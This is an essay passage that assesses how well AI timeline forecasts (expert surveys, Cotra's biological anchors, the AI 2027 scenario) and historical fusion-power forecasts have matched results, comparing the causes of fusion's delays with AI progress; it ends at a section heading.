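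The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, noticed that the data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction. They had taken the 62 predictions labelled "expert authority" as the experts' and the other 33 as everyone else's, so several people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. When AI Impacts re-sorted the predictions by occupation, it found that people who worked specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers.

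The clustering of forecasts at 15 to 25 years still holds despite this criticism, but it doesn't show that those forecasts were wrong. A twenty-year forecast made in 1965 was wrong, but one made in 2010 might turn out to be nearly right. Most of the forecasts now being debated are also much shorter. Patel, Hassabis and Christiano expect their milestones in one to four years, or think this reasonably likely, so critics can't dismiss their forecasts as the usual twenty-year guess.

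### What researchers expected

Most of the 95 predictions came from people who had chosen to make one in public, a problem that surveys avoid. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report that the experts they surveyed gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, by 2040 to 2050. The experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that.

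Since 2016, AI Impacts has run larger surveys with a higher bar, which is that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast in the first survey gave a 50% chance of this by 2061, and by 2022 that date had moved only to 2059, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). A year later it was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 24 in seven years, whereas dates for fusion power have tended to move later.

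These dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every human occupation. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the answers should have been similar. Yet the 50% date for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats such framing effects as one of the main weaknesses of expert surveys. If answers about two nearly identical events are decades apart, respondents probably don't have a firm forecast of either.

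AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 with 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, summed up their views in its title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought." But Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The median in the 2023 survey had been 2050, so the date moved a few years later even though OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in September 2024.

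In September 2026, OpenAI's model produced a computer-checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The researchers had expected a proof to take about 30 years, but it came in less than two.

Experts who answered later did only somewhat better. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly asking its LEAP panel of experts the same kinds of questions. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). A quarter put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, gave only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few to predict it, in July 2025, and Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

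Lee notes that LEAP's median date for AGI, 2050, comes from a round of questions that ended on 11 May 2026. The experts answered before the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's report on Anthropic, so they might well give an earlier date now.

An early LEAP result also shows how a survey can mislead. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, then estimated what share of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these shares as if they were probabilities. But someone who gives the moderate scenario a 60% chance might expect 90% of panelists to choose it. After critics pointed this out, the institute revised both its report and *Introducing LEAP*. Another critic objected that even the "slow" scenario described AI that could do standard tasks in homes and factories, which left no good option for people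 who expected less.

### Who did best on the last 18 months?

In October 2026, Todd published the broadest recent scoring of AI forecasts. He compared forecasts by several groups, including his own from early 2025 and those from LEAP, with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic.

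| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours (most forecasters); 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

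Todd forecast higher scores on the two benchmarks than most people did. He expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but AI came close to that level more than three years early. He thinks he may have been too optimistic only about revenue, for which his median forecast was $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one, but the fast trend continued. He also underestimated how much small gains on a new benchmark can mean. If a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that still fails nearly every question may be only a few doublings from answering most of them correctly.

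Forecasts in official reports were also too slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, projected that AI would complete software projects several hours long with 80% reliability by 2027 or 2028, assuming the length of projects it could complete kept doubling every seven months. By Todd's figures, AI reached three hours two months after publication.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about a wide range of risks and technologies, and 38 of the questions have since resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated how well language models would score on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that the superforecasters were further off.

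People did much better when they forecast only one year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Forecasters were also fairly close on computer use, predicting 60% against an actual score of 72.6%. They were much too low only on Cybench, a hacking test, where they predicted 62% and the actual score was 82%. Forecasters can rely on a recent trend when looking one year ahead, but over five years they have to decide whether it will last.

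The underestimates on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon are closer to one error than to three. Reinforcement learning improved mathematics and programming at the same time, so a forecaster who underestimated it would have been too low on all three. These measures also involve the kinds of work that computers can grade. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

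None of the superintelligence forecasts made by people in Todd's comparison has come due, so their accuracy on that question is unknown. A forecaster might be excellent at predicting benchmark scores and still be wrong about how high a score superintelligence requires, or about how quickly AI will learn to run a company. The results are a good reason to distrust anyone who expects AI to slow down simply because fast progress seems implausible, but they are much weaker evidence for a particular date.

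### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published the most detailed forecast of its time. She was trying to predict when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Since nobody knew how to build it, she estimated how much computing power it would take to train and when somebody could afford that much.

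She based the first estimate on several comparisons with biology. At the low end, a human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations by adulthood, so perhaps training a machine takes about that many. At the high end, evolution took something like 10^41 operations to produce the brain. She gave most of her probability to estimates in between, based on how much data a brain-sized network would need. She then projected spending, the price of chips and the efficiency of algorithms, and arrived at a median of about 2050.

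That date is still in the future, but one of her inputs, the rate at which algorithms improve, was far too low. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three years, whereas Genewein and colleagues now put the improvement at a factor of about three a year. Over five years, halving every two and a half years gives a factor of 4 and tripling every year gives 243, so her estimate was about 60 times too low.

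Commenters on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, have drawn different lessons from this. One side argues that a single wrong input can ruin an otherwise careful model. Only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra was writing, and its estimate was far too low. Another commenter suspects that social pressure had largely settled the answer beforehand, and suggests that if the algorithm estimate had been higher, Cotra might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable.

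The second commenter points to Cotra's 2022 update, which moved her median to about 2040. She made around five changes, none of which simply raised her estimate of algorithmic progress, and she attributed most of them to further thought and conversation rather than events in the world. This shows that she could have reached an earlier date in 2020 in other ways, but not why she didn't. The update also came before ChatGPT, so she wasn't reacting to the excitement it caused.

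The forecast was too slow in some respects, but its lowest anchor would have led people to expect transformative AI too soon. The largest training runs passed 10^24 operations by 2022 without producing it. Because Cotra published every step, other people could find the faulty input and recalculate, which Minsky's readers had no way to do.

### How *AI 2027* is scoring

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The story's many numbers make it easier to check than most forecasts.

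In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events as of February 2026. For each measure, they calculated the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. The overall figure was about 65%, though most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. That figure grouped similar predictions together. When they counted each prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

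By July, with more data, they had raised the overall figure to about 75%. A later update put it at 70 to 90%. Todd considers this one of the most accurate records of any forecast he looked at. The scenario was too cautious about revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The scenario covers 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 90% of its pace, the same events would take about 37 months and superintelligence would arrive in spring 2028. At 70%, they would take 47 months and it would arrive in early 2029, and at the original 65% it would arrive in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay it further, unless AI sped up the research enough to compensate. METR's later report suggests that AI is doing so.

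The forecasters are grading their own work here, and someone else might group the predictions differently. A bigger problem is that most of the measures so far concern 2025 and 2026, when the scenario describes fairly ordinary progress. The forecast could be nearly right about those years and still be wrong about the unusual part, a runaway acceleration of AI research in 2027.

### Later, then earlier

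The project's forecast dates have moved a lot since April 2025. The table shows Kokotajlo's dates, which are usually the earliest in the group. An automated coder is an AI that can take over the coding at an AI company, which is easier to achieve than SAR.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 (median) |
| November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 |
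| April 2026 | Automated coder | 2028 |
| August 2026 | SAR | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 |

Even in April 2025, 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, not his median. Many people missed the distinction, and when he later said 2030, some of them took it as an admission that the scenario had failed. The dates in the table also refer to different milestones, so not every change can be measured exactly, but the forecast dates clearly slipped by about two years during 2025 and then moved earlier throughout 2026. By November, even those among Lifland and colleagues who had expected SAR later than Kokotajlo did had moved their forecasts to 2027. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, covered the change for Defense One, a military affairs site, under a headline warning that superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year.

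Revising a forecast is reasonable when new evidence arrives, as it did here. A good forecaster's next revision should be impossible to predict. If Kokotajlo could tell in advance that next month's evidence would make him expect SAR sooner, he should already expect it sooner. Moving later and then earlier fits this rule better than always moving in the same direction, as the researcher surveys did from 2016 to 2023.

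There is a rough test for whether a forecaster changes too much. Suppose someone's probability for an event starts at *p*₀ and later stands at *p*₁. If the person uses evidence well, then on average

sum of squared changes in probability = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)

The right-hand side measures how much uncertainty has fallen. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR before 2029 a 50% chance in April 2025, 30% in November 2025, 50% in August 2026 and 80% in November 2026. The squared changes add up to 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.17, while uncertainty has fallen from 0.25 to 0.16, or by 0.09. This forecaster has moved nearly twice as much as expected. That could easily be bad luck on one question, but the same result across dozens of unrelated questions would be strong evidence of overreaction.

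The November revision is worrying because the group made it in response to a speedup it had given less than a 4% chance in August. A well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised like that about one time in 25, so the group may have been unlucky, but more likely its distributions were too narrow. If so, they may still be too narrow, and SAR could come early in 2027 or well after it.

This does little to weaken the claim that superintelligence within ten years is credible, because every date in the table falls within ten years of the forecast. The swings in these dates are a much bigger problem for anyone deciding whether to prepare for 2027 or 2030.

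### Who makes forecasts, and what they gain

People who expect nothing dramatic from AI seldom publish predictions about it, so public predictions come disproportionately from people who expect a lot. AI Impacts compared public predictions with survey answers and found that the public ones put human-level AI roughly a decade earlier. Surveys of researchers also have this bias to some extent, because people who think AI has little future tend to go into other fields.

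Grace answers several such worries in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. For the 2023 survey, her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered to pay them, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% took part. Only 10.3% of respondents were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts can't have dominated the results. The team did find that people who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than others did, a bias that would have made the survey's dates too late. Grace still calls the forecasts rough estimates that nobody has much reason to consider highly reliable.

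Forecasters on both sides have incentives that could bias them. The head of an AI company needs investors to believe that the next few years will be extraordinary, and its employees often own shares in it. Safety organisations attract more attention and donations when superintelligence seems near. A well-known sceptic who changes sides has to admit to years of bad predictions. These incentives are a reason to check forecasts against results, but they don't show which way a particular forecaster is wrong. In Todd's comparison, the company leaders had the most to gain from hype, yet they were more accurate than the superforecasters, who had little to gain from it.

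AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows a much worse record for public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted only one as a hit, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Musk's is the closest of these to a forecast of superintelligence.

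Five predictions are a very small sample, and the site deliberately picks the loudest ones, which are probably bolder than average. It also marks a prediction as a miss whether it is six months or 30 years late. Todd looks at the delay instead. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months usually takes six to 18 months.

That amounts to multiplying their waiting times by one to three. Hassabis said in October that AGI was two to three years away, so the rule would put it between late 2028 and late 2035. The later date would leave little more than a year to get from AGI to superintelligence by the end of 2036. But the rule comes from predictions about the next few months, and ten-year forecasts can slip much further. Simon and Newell's chess prediction was specific, yet it took about four times as long to come true as they had said.

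## What happened to forecasts of fusion power

Fusion power is the critics' favourite example of a forecast that slipped by decades. In the 1950s American researchers predicted a demonstration reactor within ten years, and some seventy years later nobody has sold electricity from fusion. But in 1976 the US government published a forecast of how much funding each target date would require, and over the next two decades it spent less than a third of that amount.

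Fusion, the process that powers the Sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. Most projects use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because they fuse at a lower temperature than other fuels. They still have to reach about 100 million degrees Celsius, which turns them into a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from the nuclei. The plasma quickly loses its heat if it touches the wall of its container, so magnetic confinement uses magnetic fields to hold it away from the wall, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Inertial confinement uses powerful lasers to crush a tiny pellet of fuel so fast that it fuses before it can fly apart.

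### From energy gain to electricity

News of fusion breakthroughs can be confusing because researchers measure energy gain in several ways. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, define these among others:

- Fuel gain is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy that the fuel absorbs.
- Scientific gain is the fusion energy released divided by all the heating energy sent into the plasma or aimed at the pellet. Researchers call a scientific gain of 1 breakeven.
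- Engineering gain is the electricity a plant sends to the grid divided by the electricity it uses to keep itself running.

Suppose a plant's heaters turn half of their electricity into heating power, and its turbines turn 40% of all the heat into electricity. If *Q* is the scientific gain, then

engineering gain = 0.5 × 0.4 × (*Q* + 1) − 1

At breakeven this plant would generate less than half the electricity it used. It would need a scientific gain of 4 to power its own heaters, and at a gain of 10 it could sell 1.2 units of electricity for every unit it used. A real plant would also need power for magnets, pumps and cooling, and it would earn nothing while shut for repairs. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical power probably requires a scientific gain of about 20 for magnetic confinement and 100 for lasers.

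### A price for every date

The oil embargo of 1973–74 made energy a national concern in the United States, and funding for fusion grew quickly. In July 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which then ran the US fusion programme, estimated how soon magnetic confinement could lead to a demonstration power plant. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* sets out five levels of effort, called Logics, because the White House and Congress would decide how much to spend. The costs in the table run from fiscal year 1978 to the plant's first operation, in 1978 dollars.

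| Level of effort | Demonstration plant | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I: research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | No estimate |
| Logic II: moderate growth, one step at a time | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV: accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V: maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

A faster program was cheaper up to a point, because the government would pay running costs for fewer years. Logic V cost more because it involved building many more machines in parallel.

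ERDA worked out Logic III in the most detail. Under this plan, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton would start up in 1981, followed by a machine to test ignition around 1985, an experimental power reactor in 1991 and the demonstration plant in 1998. With the same general level of funding, good experimental results could bring the demonstration plant forward to 1995, and disappointing ones could delay it to 2005. The latest date in ERDA's tables for Logic III was 2012, for a case in which a backup design replaced the tokamak and also did poorly.

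### The warning of 1979

Three years later the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), Congress's auditor, reviewed the programme. In *Fusion* (1979), GAO warned Congress not to count on fusion for the near or medium term. It also asked the Department of Energy, which had taken over from ERDA, to stop overstating fusion's prospects and to describe it as a long-term option with "unknown potential for becoming a viable commercial energy source."

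GAO's main evidence was a record of missed dates for breakeven, a much easier goal than a power plant. In 1973 officials expected magnetic confinement to break even in the late 1970s, and by 1979 they expected it in the mid-1980s. In 1975 they told Congress that inertial confinement would break even in fiscal 1978. It did so in December 2022, about 47 years after the forecast instead of three.

The 1976 plan was also already slipping. The programme received 7% less than it had requested in fiscal 1977 and 28% less in fiscal 1978, and officials told GAO that they would miss the dates in Logic III. They protected the physics experiments and cut reactor engineering by a third in 1978. GAO thought this sensible because there was little point in engineering a reactor before anyone knew that the physics worked. GAO itself estimated that fusion would become a significant energy source between 2025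 and 2050 if everything went to plan.

### The Act and the money

Congress took the optimistic view in the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, which made it a national goal to operate a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century", roughly the date in Logic III. The Act also required an engineering test machine by 1990. Congress found that money, rather than technical barriers, was limiting progress, and that an accelerated programme would need its budget to double within seven years. The Department of Energy had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980).

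The Act set goals but did not fund them. In fiscal 1983 the programme received $466 million, 24% less than the Act envisaged, according to GAO's *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983). By then the Department of Energy had dropped both the engineering machine and the demonstration plant, and planned a single intermediate reactor instead. Under the Act's planned doubling, the budget would have reached $788 million in fiscal 1988, but Congress appropriated $335 million.

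*Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) lists the appropriation for every year. In 1978 dollars, the appropriations for fiscal 1978 to 1998 total about $4.5 billion, 29% of what Logic III required over those years. In fiscal 1995, Logic III required just over $1 billion, and the programme received the equivalent of about $170 million. From fiscal 1980 onwards, it received less each year than even Logic II, the slow plan for 2005, required.

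Official target dates for fusion power changed with its funding. In 1984 a congressional committee complained that the Department of Energy now put practical fusion power 40 to 50 years away. In 1990 an advisory committee recommended 2025 for a demonstration plant, assuming the budget would nearly double by 1996. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) recounts that Congress instead cut the budget, and the department's advisers then drew up a programme with no target date.

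### Did the date keep receding?

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke that fusion is always thirty years away. They collected estimates of how far off fusion was from 45 publications dated 1986 to 2022, separated those for a demonstration plant from those for a commercial one, and fitted a curve to each group. Their headline figures match the curve for demonstration plants. Adding each estimated wait to the year of the estimate gives a target date.

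| Year | Years away | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| About 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| About 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
| About 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

Between 1993 and 2003, the predicted date for fusion power slipped by 19 years, which is worse than the one year per year in the joke. It slipped by almost ten more years in the following decade and then held steady. Takeda and colleagues conclude that expectations are improving at an increasing rate. That is fair for the last decade, but a forecast date should hold steady anyway.

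A shrinking wait can look like progress even when the expected date is moving later. On the straight-line trends, the expected wait fell over the whole period by 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and by 4.3 for a commercial one. It would have fallen by ten if people had kept to a fixed date. Neither trend is statistically significant. If expectations had no trend, chance alone would produce slopes this large about one time in five or six. The curves fit significantly better, so the rise and fall in pessimism is more credible than the long-run improvement.

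The data are also rather strange. About a dozen of the 45 publications were quoting the joke or something close to it, and Takeda and colleagues counted each as a forecast. They recorded a 2011 book as predicting 50 years, although its author mentioned that figure to dispel it. They recorded a forecast of eight years from a report that most fusion companies expected no electricity on any grid until the 2030s "at the earliest". Most of the jokes are about commercial plants, so they affect the figures in the table less. But only one of the demonstration-plant forecasts predates 2000, and it is from 1989, so the figure for 1993 comes mostly from the fitted curve.

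Takeda and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search the literature systematically and that many such remarks are opinions rather than technical assessments. Their review shows reasonably well how people talked about fusion, but it is a poor measure of what the best-informed experts believed.

### What the experiments achieved

The physics has a much better record. A fusion plasma needs to be hot and dense enough, and to hold its heat for long enough. Researchers often multiply temperature, density and confinement time to get the triple product, which they can compare across very different machines. Wurzel and Hsu compiled triple products for experiments since the 1950s.

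The triple product can mislead, because density and confinement time can make up for each other but neither can make up for a low temperature. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) gives the example of MagLIF, an American experiment whose triple product is about what a tokamak would need for breakeven. Its fuel was at only about 30 million degrees, while the breakeven line assumes more than 200 million, so MagLIF was much further from breakeven than one would judge from its triple product alone.

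Tokamaks improved extremely fast for about thirty years. Rowberg cites data from the Princeton laboratory showing that their fusion power rose almost a trillionfold by 2000, which is about 40 doublings, or one every nine months. The increase looks so large partly because the first tokamaks produced hardly any fusion, but the later machines were impressive too. By the end of 1997, TFTR and the Joint European Torus (JET) in England had each produced over 10 million watts of fusion power, though only for seconds.

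TFTR's triple product from 1996 is still the highest for any tokamak. JET's scientific gain from 1997, between 0.6 and 0.7, is also still the tokamak record, so no tokamak has broken even. JET later set new records for the energy released in one experiment, with 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 in 2023, but its gains were only 0.33 and 0.37. Its operators were testing longer pulses rather than trying to maximise gain.

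Laser fusion took longer and got further. In May 1978 the best result from Shiva, a laser at the Livermore laboratory in California, was more than 100,000 times too small for breakeven. On 5 December 2022 Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF) released 1.5 times as much fusion energy as its lasers delivered to the target, a gain of 1.5. This was the first controlled fusion experiment of any kind to pass breakeven, and it met the US National Academies' definition of ignition. It came almost 45 years after Shiva's result, and gain had doubled about every two and a half years on average. By April 2025 NIF had passed breakeven eight times and reached a gain of 4.13.

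These gains are measured against only the laser light that reaches the target. NIF's lasers take roughly 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver about two, so the heat from even its best shot equaled less than 3% of the electricity that went in. Researchers built NIF for single shots, but according to GAO's 1979 review, a commercial laser plant would have to fire about ten times a second and use up to a million pellets a day.

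### Where fusion stands in late 2026

The largest public project is ITER, a tokamak that an international partnership is building in France. Its goal is a fuel gain of 10. Design work began in 1985, and in 2024 the project's managers moved its first experiments with deuterium and tritium from 2035 to 2039. Even if ITER succeeds, it won't generate electricity, because it is an experiment with no turbines.

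Private companies promise much earlier dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building SPARC, a smaller tokamak with stronger magnets, and aims for a fuel gain of at least 2. At the start of 2026 the company planned to switch SPARC on in 2027, and it wants to open a power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. Helion, which uses pulses of magnetic compression, signed a contract in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. In a 2022 industry survey that Takeda and colleagues cite, three out of four companies expected to generate fusion power in the 2030s.

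These forecasts will soon be easy to check. If SPARC passes breakeven in 2027 or 2028, it will be the first tokamak to do so, about half a century after the first official target date. But SPARC is an experiment, and most of the work on a power plant would remain even if it succeeded. Helion has made a much bolder promise, to sell electricity from a plant within about two years.

### Why fusion was late

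Fusion's record helps us judge other forecasts, including those about AI, only if we know why fusion was delayed. The delay had at least four causes, which mattered at different times.

Before 1970, forecasts of fusion power failed mostly because of unexpected physics. According to GAO, researchers thought from 1951 to about 1958 that the necessary temperature, density and confinement would be relatively simple to achieve. They reached a sufficient density in 1953 and a sufficient temperature in 1962, but never all three conditions at once, because the plasma kept escaping. Much of the progress after 1969 came from the tokamak, a Soviet design that American laboratories had not been working on.

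Physics continued to cause delays after that. In 2004 Dean expected NIF to try for ignition around 2010. The government paid for the laser and Livermore finished it in 2009, but NIF didn't achieve ignition until the end of 2022. Lack of money can't explain much of that delay. TFTR is another test, because it was the one major tokamak in ERDA's sequence that the United States built. It started up in December 1982, about a year and a half late. The Department of Energy expected it to break even in 1986, but it never did. Congress's claim in 1980 that technical barriers weren't limiting progress was therefore too optimistic.

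Lack of money was probably the main reason the United States had no demonstration plant by 2000. Even if the physics had gone well, the programme couldn't have built four machines in sequence with 29% of the planned budget. The Department of Energy cancelled an ignition machine in the early 1990s, and Congress's cuts ended a successor to TFTR in 1995. TFTR itself closed in 1997, and the United States left ITER a year later, though it has since rejoined. Dean thinks magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition by 2004 if the government had built the ignition machine. He chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan, so he has a reason to blame the budget, but the figures support his claim that the plan was badly underfunded.

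The plan might not have worked even with full funding. By 2000 Europe and Japan both had considerably larger fusion programmes than the United States, but neither had a demonstration plant or was close to having one. Slow progress also contributed to smaller budgets, which slowed progress further. Rowberg suggests that Congress's support began to weaken in the 1980s partly because practical fusion power had come to look several decades away. Falling oil prices and pressure on the federal budget also mattered.

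Each experiment also takes years. In Logic III, each machine after TFTR needed six or seven years to build, and engineers had to learn from one before they committed to the next. Even if nothing went wrong, three machines in a row took the plan from 1979 to 1998. More money could shorten this by building some machines in parallel, as in Logic V, but at a greater risk of building the wrong one. The machines also get more expensive. Rowberg gives 1999 estimates of less than $10 million to explore a new concept and up to $3 billion for a facility at the energy-development stage. At that price, governments look for partners, who must agree on a design, a site and each country's share of the cost. If ITER keeps to its present schedule, its first experiments with deuterium and tritium will come 54 years after design work began.

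Engineering a complete plant has caused less of the delay so far, mainly because no project has got far enough to face all of the problems involved. Fast neutrons damage the reactor's inner wall, and in 1979 GAO expected a wall made from the materials then available to last ten years at most. The plant has to make its own tritium from lithium, because tritium is so rare in nature. It also has to refuel a burning plasma, remove the helium that builds up in it, and run for months at a time. Rowberg expected these problems to be about as hard as the underlying science. Researchers also started on them later than ERDA had intended, because the cuts of the late 1970s fell most heavily on reactor engineering.

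The best machine for proving the physics may not be the best one for a power station. Experts from the utility industry told GAO that tokamaks might be too complex to be economical. Most fusion researchers thought glass lasers, the kind NIF uses, were unsuitable for a commercial plant because heat builds up in the glass and keeps them from firing often enough. A company could therefore pass breakeven and still have to change its design. Even a working demonstration plant might not produce power at a competitive price, since the 1980 Act did not require it to compete with other sources of energy. Energy officials told GAO that widespread use would come about twenty years after the demonstration plant.

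## Whether AI is like fusion

Critics who compare AI with fusion argue that experts promised both technologies within a few decades and missed their dates for much the same reasons. They conclude that a promise of superintelligence within ten years deserves the discount that people now apply to promises of fusion power. That discount could be severe. In the 1950s American researchers predicted a demonstration reactor within ten years, an estimate that was too short by a factor of at least seven. The same factor would move the forecast for superintelligence from 2036 to 2096 or later.

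Chambers (2026), in *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away*, expects AGI to stay 5 to 10 years away, as fusion has. World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* applies to AI the older joke that fusion is always 20 years away. Donovan (2025), a longtime advocate of fusion, writes in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* that assurances that "utopia is just one round of investment away" sound familiar.

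### The case that AI is further off than fusion

The LessWrong post *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion* argues that AGI is no closer than commercial fusion and probably much further away. According to the post, scientists fully understand the physical laws behind fusion, agree that an existing blueprint will work, and have tens of billions of dollars to build it. It claims that for AGI, nobody agrees on the underlying rules, most experts think no existing blueprint will work at any scale, and the largest projects cost tens of millions.

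One commenter answered that fusion experts keep underestimating how long progress will take, while AI experts keep overestimating it. The author replied that people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century. Both are partly right, because early AI forecasts were far too optimistic and most recent ones have been too cautious.

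Another commenter doubted that the author's three conditions predict much. In the Second World War, Germany planned a railway with tracks three metres apart but never built it, although it needed no dramatic new technology. People did land on the Moon and put computers in their pockets. Even a well-understood technology gets built only if somebody wants it enough to pay for it.

### Money, experiments and products

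The post's figures for AI spending are long out of date. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, made capital investments of $51.4 billion, most of them for AI, according to 商傳媒's *Waymo自動駕駛營收成長虧損擴大 Alphabet仍重金投資AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's results. The fastest fusion plan of 1976, which Congress never funded, would have cost $20.1 billion, or roughly $100 billion in today's money. Alphabet now spends that much in about six months. Some of its spending pays for serving customers rather than for research, but a shortage of money, which did much to delay fusion, isn't holding AI back today.

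Funding could become a problem for AI later if investors lose patience, as Congress did with fusion. AI spending must also keep growing for progress to stay on trend, and fusion's planners never asked for growth on this scale.

AI experiments are much faster than fusion experiments. Each large machine in the 1976 plan needed six or seven years, while AI companies release new models every few months and run many smaller tests in between. If an idea fails, they usually find out in days or weeks.

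Fusion's history is still a reason to be careful about extending trends. The fusion power of tokamaks doubled about every nine months for some thirty years. In 1997 the best tokamak reached a gain of at least 0.6, where 1 is breakeven. If gain had kept doubling every nine months, a tokamak would have broken even within seven months. Twenty-nine years later none has, in large part because the next big machine, ITER, is still under construction. The trend lasted only as long as governments kept paying for larger machines. AI's trend could end the same way if the next training run needs power stations that nobody has built. I think this is the best argument for the comparison, but it is weaker because AI doesn't depend on size alone. Better algorithms also get more out of chips that companies already own.

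AI can also earn money before it reaches superintelligence. A fusion plant that generates 90% of the electricity it uses is worthless as a power station, but a language model that does 90% of a programmer's task may be worth a lot. Fusion researchers had to seek funding for each new machine by promising results far in the future, while AI companies can cover part of their costs from sales.

Early products can also pull research in the wrong direction. Donovan complains that hype moves money away from hard engineering problems and into quick investments. If superintelligence needs a design quite unlike an LLM, the commercial success of LLMs might delay it by keeping researchers working on them.

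### Known laws and missing parts

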